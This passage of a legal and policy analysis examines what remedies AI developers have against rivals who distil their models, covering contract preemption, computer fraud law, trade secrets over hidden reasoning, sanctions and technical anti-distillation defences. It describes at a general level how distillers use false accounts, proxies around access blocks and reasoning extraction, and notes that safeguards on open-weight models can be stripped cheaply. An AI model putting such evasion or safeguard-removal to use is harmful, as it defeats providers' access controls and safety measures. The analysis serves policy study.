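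Providers have other arguments against preemption. Henderson and Lemley accept that a promise to pay makes express preemption less likely, even in courts that otherwise apply it strictly, and API customers pay for what they use. Anthropic's wording may also help it, because a ban on using a service to build a competitor looks less like copyright than a ban on using the text does. Copyright gives its owner no general right to stop people from competing or from asking a machine to grade their work.

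The answer may depend on the court. Henderson and Lemley count the Second, Sixth and "perhaps" Ninth Circuits among those that reject *ProCD*. In 2017, Guy Rub, a law professor they cite, listed the Ninth among the courts that follow it. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts direct most court cases. But an arbitrator would probably decide the question first in a damages claim, and courts rarely overturn arbitrators for errors of law.

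Henderson and Lemley also raise antitrust law, because courts are more suspicious of a company that makes customers promise not to compete than of one that refuses to deal with them. They cite a 2024 case in which a judge let a suit proceed that accused LinkedIn of giving better API access to companies that made such a promise. But a distiller would ordinarily need to show harm to competition across the market, which would be difficult while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese developers all offer competing models.

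### Outputs without a human author

In the United States, a work needs a human author to receive copyright. The Copyright Office refused to register an AI-generated work on this ground in February 2022, and it issued general guidance on AI outputs in March 2023. It compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, because the model decides how to carry them out. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that a human author is necessary, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2026, according to Terms.Law's *How do other AI platforms compare?*

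This makes preemption harder to predict. Section 301 covers "works of authorship" within the subject matter of copyright. Courts have often applied it to material that copyright doesn't protect, such as facts within a larger work, because otherwise states could restrict what Congress had left free. But a provider could argue that text with no human author is not a work of authorship, so section 301 doesn't apply. In *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit reasoned similarly about ideas. Henderson and Lemley hope other courts will ignore that decision.

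The argument has the odd result that the provider would gain more control over a text because no human wrote it. It also does not rule out conflict preemption, because a court could still find that the contract obstructs the aims of copyright law.

### Buyers who never accepted the terms

Even an enforceable contract binds only its parties. As Henderson and Lemley point out, a customer can post outputs online and a competitor can train on them without having agreed to the provider's terms. *ProCD* does not help the provider, since Easterbrook upheld the licence partly because it did not bind outsiders.

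SenseTime reportedly bought Claude transcripts that had passed from intermediaries to data vendors. An intermediary that resold access to Claude without permission would have broken Anthropic's terms. So would a vendor that had its own account and knowingly helped someone train a competing model. But a company that had never accepted the terms would not break them by buying the transcripts.

Anthropic could instead accuse such a buyer of interference with contract, which means deliberately causing someone else to break an agreement. The buyer might be liable if it ordered new transcripts knowing that the vendor would have to break Anthropic's terms to collect them, but probably not if it bought an existing set, because the breach had already happened. Preemption is a risk here too, since X lost its interference claim against Bright Data.

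### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It is mainly a criminal statute, but victims can also sue. They don't need to prove that the information was secret or that the defendant accepted any terms.

Breaking the terms of use is generally not enough for liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police officer took money to look up a license plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he did not violate the CFAA, because he had access to the database for his work and his improper reason for using it did not matter. By the same reasoning, a customer with permission to use a model doesn't commit computer fraud simply by using it to train a competitor.

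A CFAA claim is stronger if the provider has cut the customer off. Sokhansanj considers the CFAA more promising than trade secret law against companies that return through false accounts or through proxies that hide where requests come from. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. Distillation differs because a false account does not usually give access to records reserved for someone else.

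*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is a closer match, and it binds federal courts in California. Power ran a website that combined people's social media accounts. It kept using Facebook, with its own users' permission, after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its network address. The Ninth Circuit held that Power was acting without authorisation once it received the letter. An AI provider would be in a similar position if it banned a rival by name, but that is difficult when the rival conceals its identity by using thousands of accounts.

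OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their APIs in China. If a provider blocks Chinese network addresses and a Chinese company uses a proxy to get around the block, the provider can argue that the company never had permission to use the API at all. A list of supported countries in the terms would be much weaker evidence that access was unauthorized, because the Court in *Van Buren* focused on barriers to access.

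The CFAA also offers limited compensation. To sue, a provider would usually need to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. These can include the cost of investigating the intrusion and revenue lost while a service was down, but probably not sales lost to a better competing model.

### Copyright and unfair competition

Copyright gives providers very little protection against distillation. If anyone owns the copyright in an output, it is most likely a user who wrote a creative prompt or heavily edited the answer. Copyright may protect the provider's code, but distillation doesn't copy that code, because the student model runs on its own developer's software. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects even the teacher's weights, since an automated process sets billions of numbers that no person chooses individually. They also expect little help from the Digital Millennium Copyright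 Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

British law might give a provider slightly more protection. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements for creating it, which could mean the developer or the user. Anthropic assigns its rights in outputs only to customers who comply with its terms, so it might argue that it kept any British copyright in outputs that went to a distiller. But the same clause also states, without that condition, that customers own their outputs.

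In the United States, preemption also blocks many unfair competition claims against rivals that profit from someone else's investment. In *Lipscher v. LRP Publications* (2001), the Eleventh Circuit rejected unfair competition claims over a database that copyright did not protect.

One narrow exception goes back to 1918, when the Supreme Court let the Associated Press stop a rival news agency from copying its fresh reports. Some states still recognise such a claim, but only for time-sensitive information. A developer's lead over its rivals may last only months, but a model output such as the solution to an algebra problem is not time-sensitive.

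### The charge of inconsistency

AI developers trained their models on text from billions of web pages, mostly without asking. They defend this in court as fair use, but forbid competitors to train on their models' outputs. Henderson and Lemley call this an "uncomfortable asymmetry". Sokhansanj adds that the developers also benefited from open-source software and published research.

The developers' best answer is that reading a public web page is different from opening a paid account under a false name and breaking a promise not to compete. Alsup's June 2025 ruling in a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic gives that distinction some support. He held that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. How a company gets its material can therefore matter as well as how it uses it, although in that case it was Anthropic, a developer,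 that had obtained some material wrongfully.

Developers can also argue that a distilled model directly replaces the product it learned from. This is less convincing, because news publishers and authors make the same complaint about chatbots. The inconsistency is not itself a defence to breach of contract, but it could influence a court deciding whether a provider's terms can override fair use.

### Which claims fit which facts

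Contract is the only claim with much chance of success against a company that distils through a single account in its own name. There is little doubt that the company accepted the terms, so the main dispute would be over preemption and, for Anthropic, the limit on damages. The CFAA becomes relevant only if the company uses the API again after the provider has revoked its access.

Breach of contract is still the best claim for recovering money from a company that uses false accounts, because it covers the first account as well as those opened after a ban. A CFAA claim is second best, and would be the best if a court found that copyright law preempted the contract claim. A trade secret claim is worth adding mainly if the company extracted hidden reasoning.

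The provider's case is weakest against someone who bought the transcripts. It may have a claim for interference with contract if the buyer arranged the collection, or a trade secret claim if the buyer had reason to know that the transcripts contained stolen reasoning. Otherwise, it can pursue only the people who supplied the transcripts.

OpenAI's allegations against DeepSeek would fit the false-account case if OpenAI could prove the accounts were DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek's models were instead trained on ChatGPT answers found on ordinary web pages, as DeepSeek's researchers suggest, OpenAI would have no good claim.

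## What legal action can do for lead times and the spread of capabilities

By early December 2026, no AI developer was publicly known to have sued a rival for distilling its model, and US prosecutors had announced no charges for it. The FBI co-signed the September advisory against Chinese developers (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*), but an advisory does not bring charges. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a criminal case about servers allegedly diverted to China in breach of export controls, not about distillation.

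The difficulty of suing a Chinese company explains only part of this. Musk admitted under oath that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models, yet OpenAI is not known to have sued xAI over it. A lawsuit could also force a developer to contradict itself. In *License to Distill*, the venture capital firm Variant notes that when Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping its website, Anthropic argued that copyright law preempted Reddit's contract claim. A federal court disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court. If Anthropic sued a distiller for breach of contract, it would have to defeat much the same preemption argument.

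### What a judgment could reach in China

US trade secret law can apply to conduct abroad. The DTSA does so if "an act in furtherance of the offense" took place in the United States. Motorola Solutions sued Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, in 2017. Hytera had hired engineers from Motorola's Malaysian office, who took thousands of confidential documents and source code with them. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that promoting the radios at American trade shows met the DTSA's requirement, so Motorola could claim Hytera's profits from sales worldwide. The court upheld about $407 million in DTSA damages, two-thirds of it punitive.

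An AI provider could point to a more direct connection to the United States, because a distiller's prompts often go to servers there. But *Motorola* expands only the DTSA's geographic reach, so the provider would still need a trade secret, most plausibly in hidden reasoning.

Collecting a money judgment depends on where the defendant has assets. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that Alibaba has a New York stock listing and American operations. DeepSeek is privately held and has no comparable presence. Variant calls potential claims against Chinese labs "a right without a remedy" because an American company could win but could rarely enforce the judgment.

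Arbitration, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts require for most claims, might help a little because China has joined the New York Convention, which requires Chinese courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. China has no equivalent treaty with the United States for court judgments. A Chinese court could still refuse to enforce an award on public policy grounds, and the provider would have to show that the company behind a false account had agreed to arbitrate.

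An injunction could order a developer to stop selling access to the student model or to remove its weights from American hosting sites. It could not recall copies that other people had already downloaded, because injunctions bind only the defendant and those who knowingly act with it. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee pointed out in their November report that users can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products. Even for Huawei and ZTE equipment, which sat in known places on American networks, Congress had to fund a $5 billion replacement programme.

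### Lawsuits and lead times

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from a think tank that favours government intervention, cites a UK government estimate of a lag of about eight months for leading Chinese open-weight models. These estimates depend on the tests used, and a model can be closer to the frontier in one skill than another, but lawsuits usually take much longer than either estimate.

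| Lead or lawsuit | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Average Chinese lag since 2023 | 7 months |
| UK estimate for leading Chinese open-weight models | 8 months |
| *xAI v. OpenAI*, from filing to final dismissal by the trial judge | 9 months |
| *Motorola v. Hytera*, from filing to jury verdict | 3 years |
| *Motorola v. Hytera*, from filing to appeal ruling | 7 years |

A lead of a given length may also matter more than it used to. According to IAPS, the UK government estimates that frontier capabilities now double every four months, down from every eight. An eight-month lead would therefore be two doublings instead of one.

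Only a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant before trial, is likely to arrive in time. The provider would have to show that it was likely to win and that money could not repair the harm. To prevent the spread of an open-weight model, it would also have to act before the rival released the weights, while the best evidence was still on the rival's computers. Serving court papers in China through official channels can take months. A later judgment could still deter other companies or restrict the rival's next model.

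### How much distillation shortens the gap

Stopping distillation would protect a developer's lead only to the extent that distillation was shortening it. Most public evidence of that effect consists of test scores, which are hard to convert precisely into months of lead time.

In January 2025, DeepSeek's researchers compared two versions of the same mid-sized Qwen model, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other on R1's outputs. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the reinforcement learning version scored 47 per cent and the distilled version 72.6 per cent. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini, and its score on the same competition rose from about 27 to 50 per cent.

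Both experiments, however, used a strong teacher to train a much weaker student. A lab whose model is already close to the teacher's level may gain less. DeepSeek's distilled model also still performed worse than R1.

Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, and has tested how much that reasoning helps a student model. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a student trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. With summaries instead of full traces, the score was 71.8 per cent. The difference suggests that hiding the full traces makes distillation less effective. To measure the whole effect of distillation, Anthropic would have to compare both scores with that of the same student trained without Claude's outputs.

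There is also circumstantial evidence that distillation helps Chinese labs. Just Security cites estimates that the United States has about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 per cent. It also cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs come close to American performance with far less computing power. More efficient training and access to restricted hardware could also help explain this. IAPS notes, for instance, that DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model in China on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips.

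Anthropic says that distillation lets competitors gain capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently, and that Chinese labs have used it extensively to keep pace. It also says Alibaba used reasoning collected from Claude to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. This links the outputs to particular models, but does not show how much worse those models would have been without Claude.

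Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that synthetic data, meaning training data generated by models, is perhaps the most useful everyday tool for improving a model. But he adds that much of the work is figuring out how to capture and scale up that data. Access to a better model's outputs does not remove the need for that work.

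Sokhansanj doubted in July 2026 that distillation explained DeepSeek's success, because DeepSeek was among China's strongest developers even though Anthropic had then attributed far less traffic to it than to Moonshot or MiniMax. Anthropic's much larger September count weakens that argument. But the count covers traffic from July, so it cannot explain models that DeepSeek had already released, including the April preview of V4. DeepSeek may have made earlier requests that Anthropic missed, or used other companies' models, but the September count is not evidence of either.

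Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports sanctions but acknowledges that the public record does not yet show how much any particular lab's development depends on distillation.

### Zhipu and Mythos Preview

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee gave an example of a short lead in a dangerous skill. They cited an American developer's September report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete, working attacks on software flaws without human help. The developer judged the model's ability comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. NIST, the US standards agency, identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by then.

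The comparison does not show that distillation was the cause. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) states that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. However, Anthropic had reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview. If it did not miss any, Zhipu matched Mythos Preview without training on that model's outputs.

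Zhipu may have learned from less capable, publicly available models. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. Zhipu's own training could also account for much of the result. Either way, withholding Mythos Preview from the public did not preserve a long lead in this skill.

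### Whether safeguards survive

In February, Anthropic argued that distilled models were unlikely to keep the safeguards of the original models. In September, it said more firmly that Claude's safeguards do not transfer when an unauthorised lab distils the model.

Some safeguards clearly do not carry over to a student model trained on a provider's answers, because they are on the provider's own systems. These include separate programs that screen prompts and answers, and bans on suspicious accounts. The student can learn from the teacher's answers to refuse dangerous requests, but only if its developer leaves the refusals in the training data.

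The student's developer can add its own safety training and filters. In October, Anthropic made the narrower claim that companies had in practice released distilled models without safeguards proportionate to their capabilities. This is partly a criticism of how those companies release models, and stopping distillation would not by itself make them more careful.

Open weights create a separate problem. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, someone with the weights of Zhipu's model can remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. This would be possible even if Zhipu had trained the model without any American outputs. Sokhansanj therefore wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to study whether distillation removes safeguards and whether open-weight models already provide the same dangerous help.

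### Technical defences

Developers can act much faster on their own systems than in court. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gave this figure for reasoning tokens.

Anthropic's defences restrict access to Claude's reasoning, block attempts to extract it and make repeated attempts more expensive. According to 许, the company also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. A court order would almost certainly take longer.

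But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and it published these results soon after introducing the defences. Distillers still have whatever they collected earlier. They can also switch to other providers' models, which is why Anthropic urged the rest of the industry to adopt similar protections.

The defences also have drawbacks. Some developers had to update their software to keep using Claude. The filters also block fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning away paying distillers, whose traffic came to trillions of tokens. A provider with less money might be reluctant to do the same.

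Much of the demand comes from people who are not trying to train a rival model. Uren describes a grey market in China that serves students, professors and software developers, sometimes at prices 70 to 90 per cent below the official ones. Some resellers keep prices low by selling their customers' conversations to model developers. Closing one lab's accounts does not end this trade, and Uren expects government attempts to disrupt it to have limited effect.

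OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This could help one company recognise a network of accounts that another has found. Just Security reports that uncertainty over antitrust law limits what the companies share. It recommends guidance from US antitrust agencies, followed by a statute protecting narrow exchanges of security information.

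### The White House memo and sanctions

The US government could impose penalties without first proving a private company's trade secret or contract claim. On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memo on distillation known as NSTM-4. In it, the office promised to share information with American developers, help them develop defences and "explore a range of measures" against foreign companies. The memo imposed no penalties. IAPS criticised it for not naming the legal powers the government would use and for not addressing distillers' access to advanced chips.

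The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would go further by requiring the government to assess, within 180 days, which foreign companies had conducted "model extraction attacks" and which resellers had helped them. The government would publish a list of the companies responsible and vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology. The president could also freeze their US assets and prohibit transactions with them.

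The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April. It still had to pass the full House and the Senate and get the president's signature. Its supporters hoped to include it in the annual defence bill. By early December, there was no public sign that it had been enacted.

Sanctions would reach some companies that private lawsuits cannot, but they might not stop distillation. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it released its September model. Broader financial sanctions could be more effective against a company such as Alibaba, which has American investors and business partners. They could also disrupt American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, as Just Security acknowledges.

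Diplomacy is another obstacle. In June, the Trump administration held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to Uren. Under the bill, the president could also withhold financial sanctions for the same reason.

IAPS wants Congress to amend H.R. 8283 so that companies found to have conducted extraction attacks are deemed to have committed significant trade secret theft. The amendment would help the government use a 2022 law that authorises sanctions for such theft. It would also avoid the main weakness of a private trade secret claim, because the government would not have to show that each output was secret.

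### Open models and competition

Sokhansanj warns that if Congress or prosecutors define distillation itself as trade secret theft, the definition could spread to private lawsuits. A few large developers would then gain new control over text they sell to customers but did not write. Smaller companies, which have less computing power and user data, could lose a way to catch up. He would instead target false accounts, evasion of bans and other wrongful means of access.

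Variant also sees distillation as a check on the largest developers, although as an investor it has a financial interest in their challengers. It expects American developers to lobby for restrictions on the use of Chinese models, partly to stop American competitors from distilling those models in turn, which the competitors could do without accepting OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms.

Developers can reasonably reply that a ban on fraudulent access would leave much distillation lawful. A company could still distil its own models, get permission from another developer or use an open-weight model whose licence allows it. NSTM-4 calls legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. The competition objection is therefore much stronger against a general property right in outputs than against penalties for using stolen credentials.

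Restrictions on Chinese models would also be a practical problem for American businesses. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States has no open-weight model that matches Chinese ones on the price and performance customers want. The first recommendations in its joint report are to build one, and American developers might need distillation to do so.
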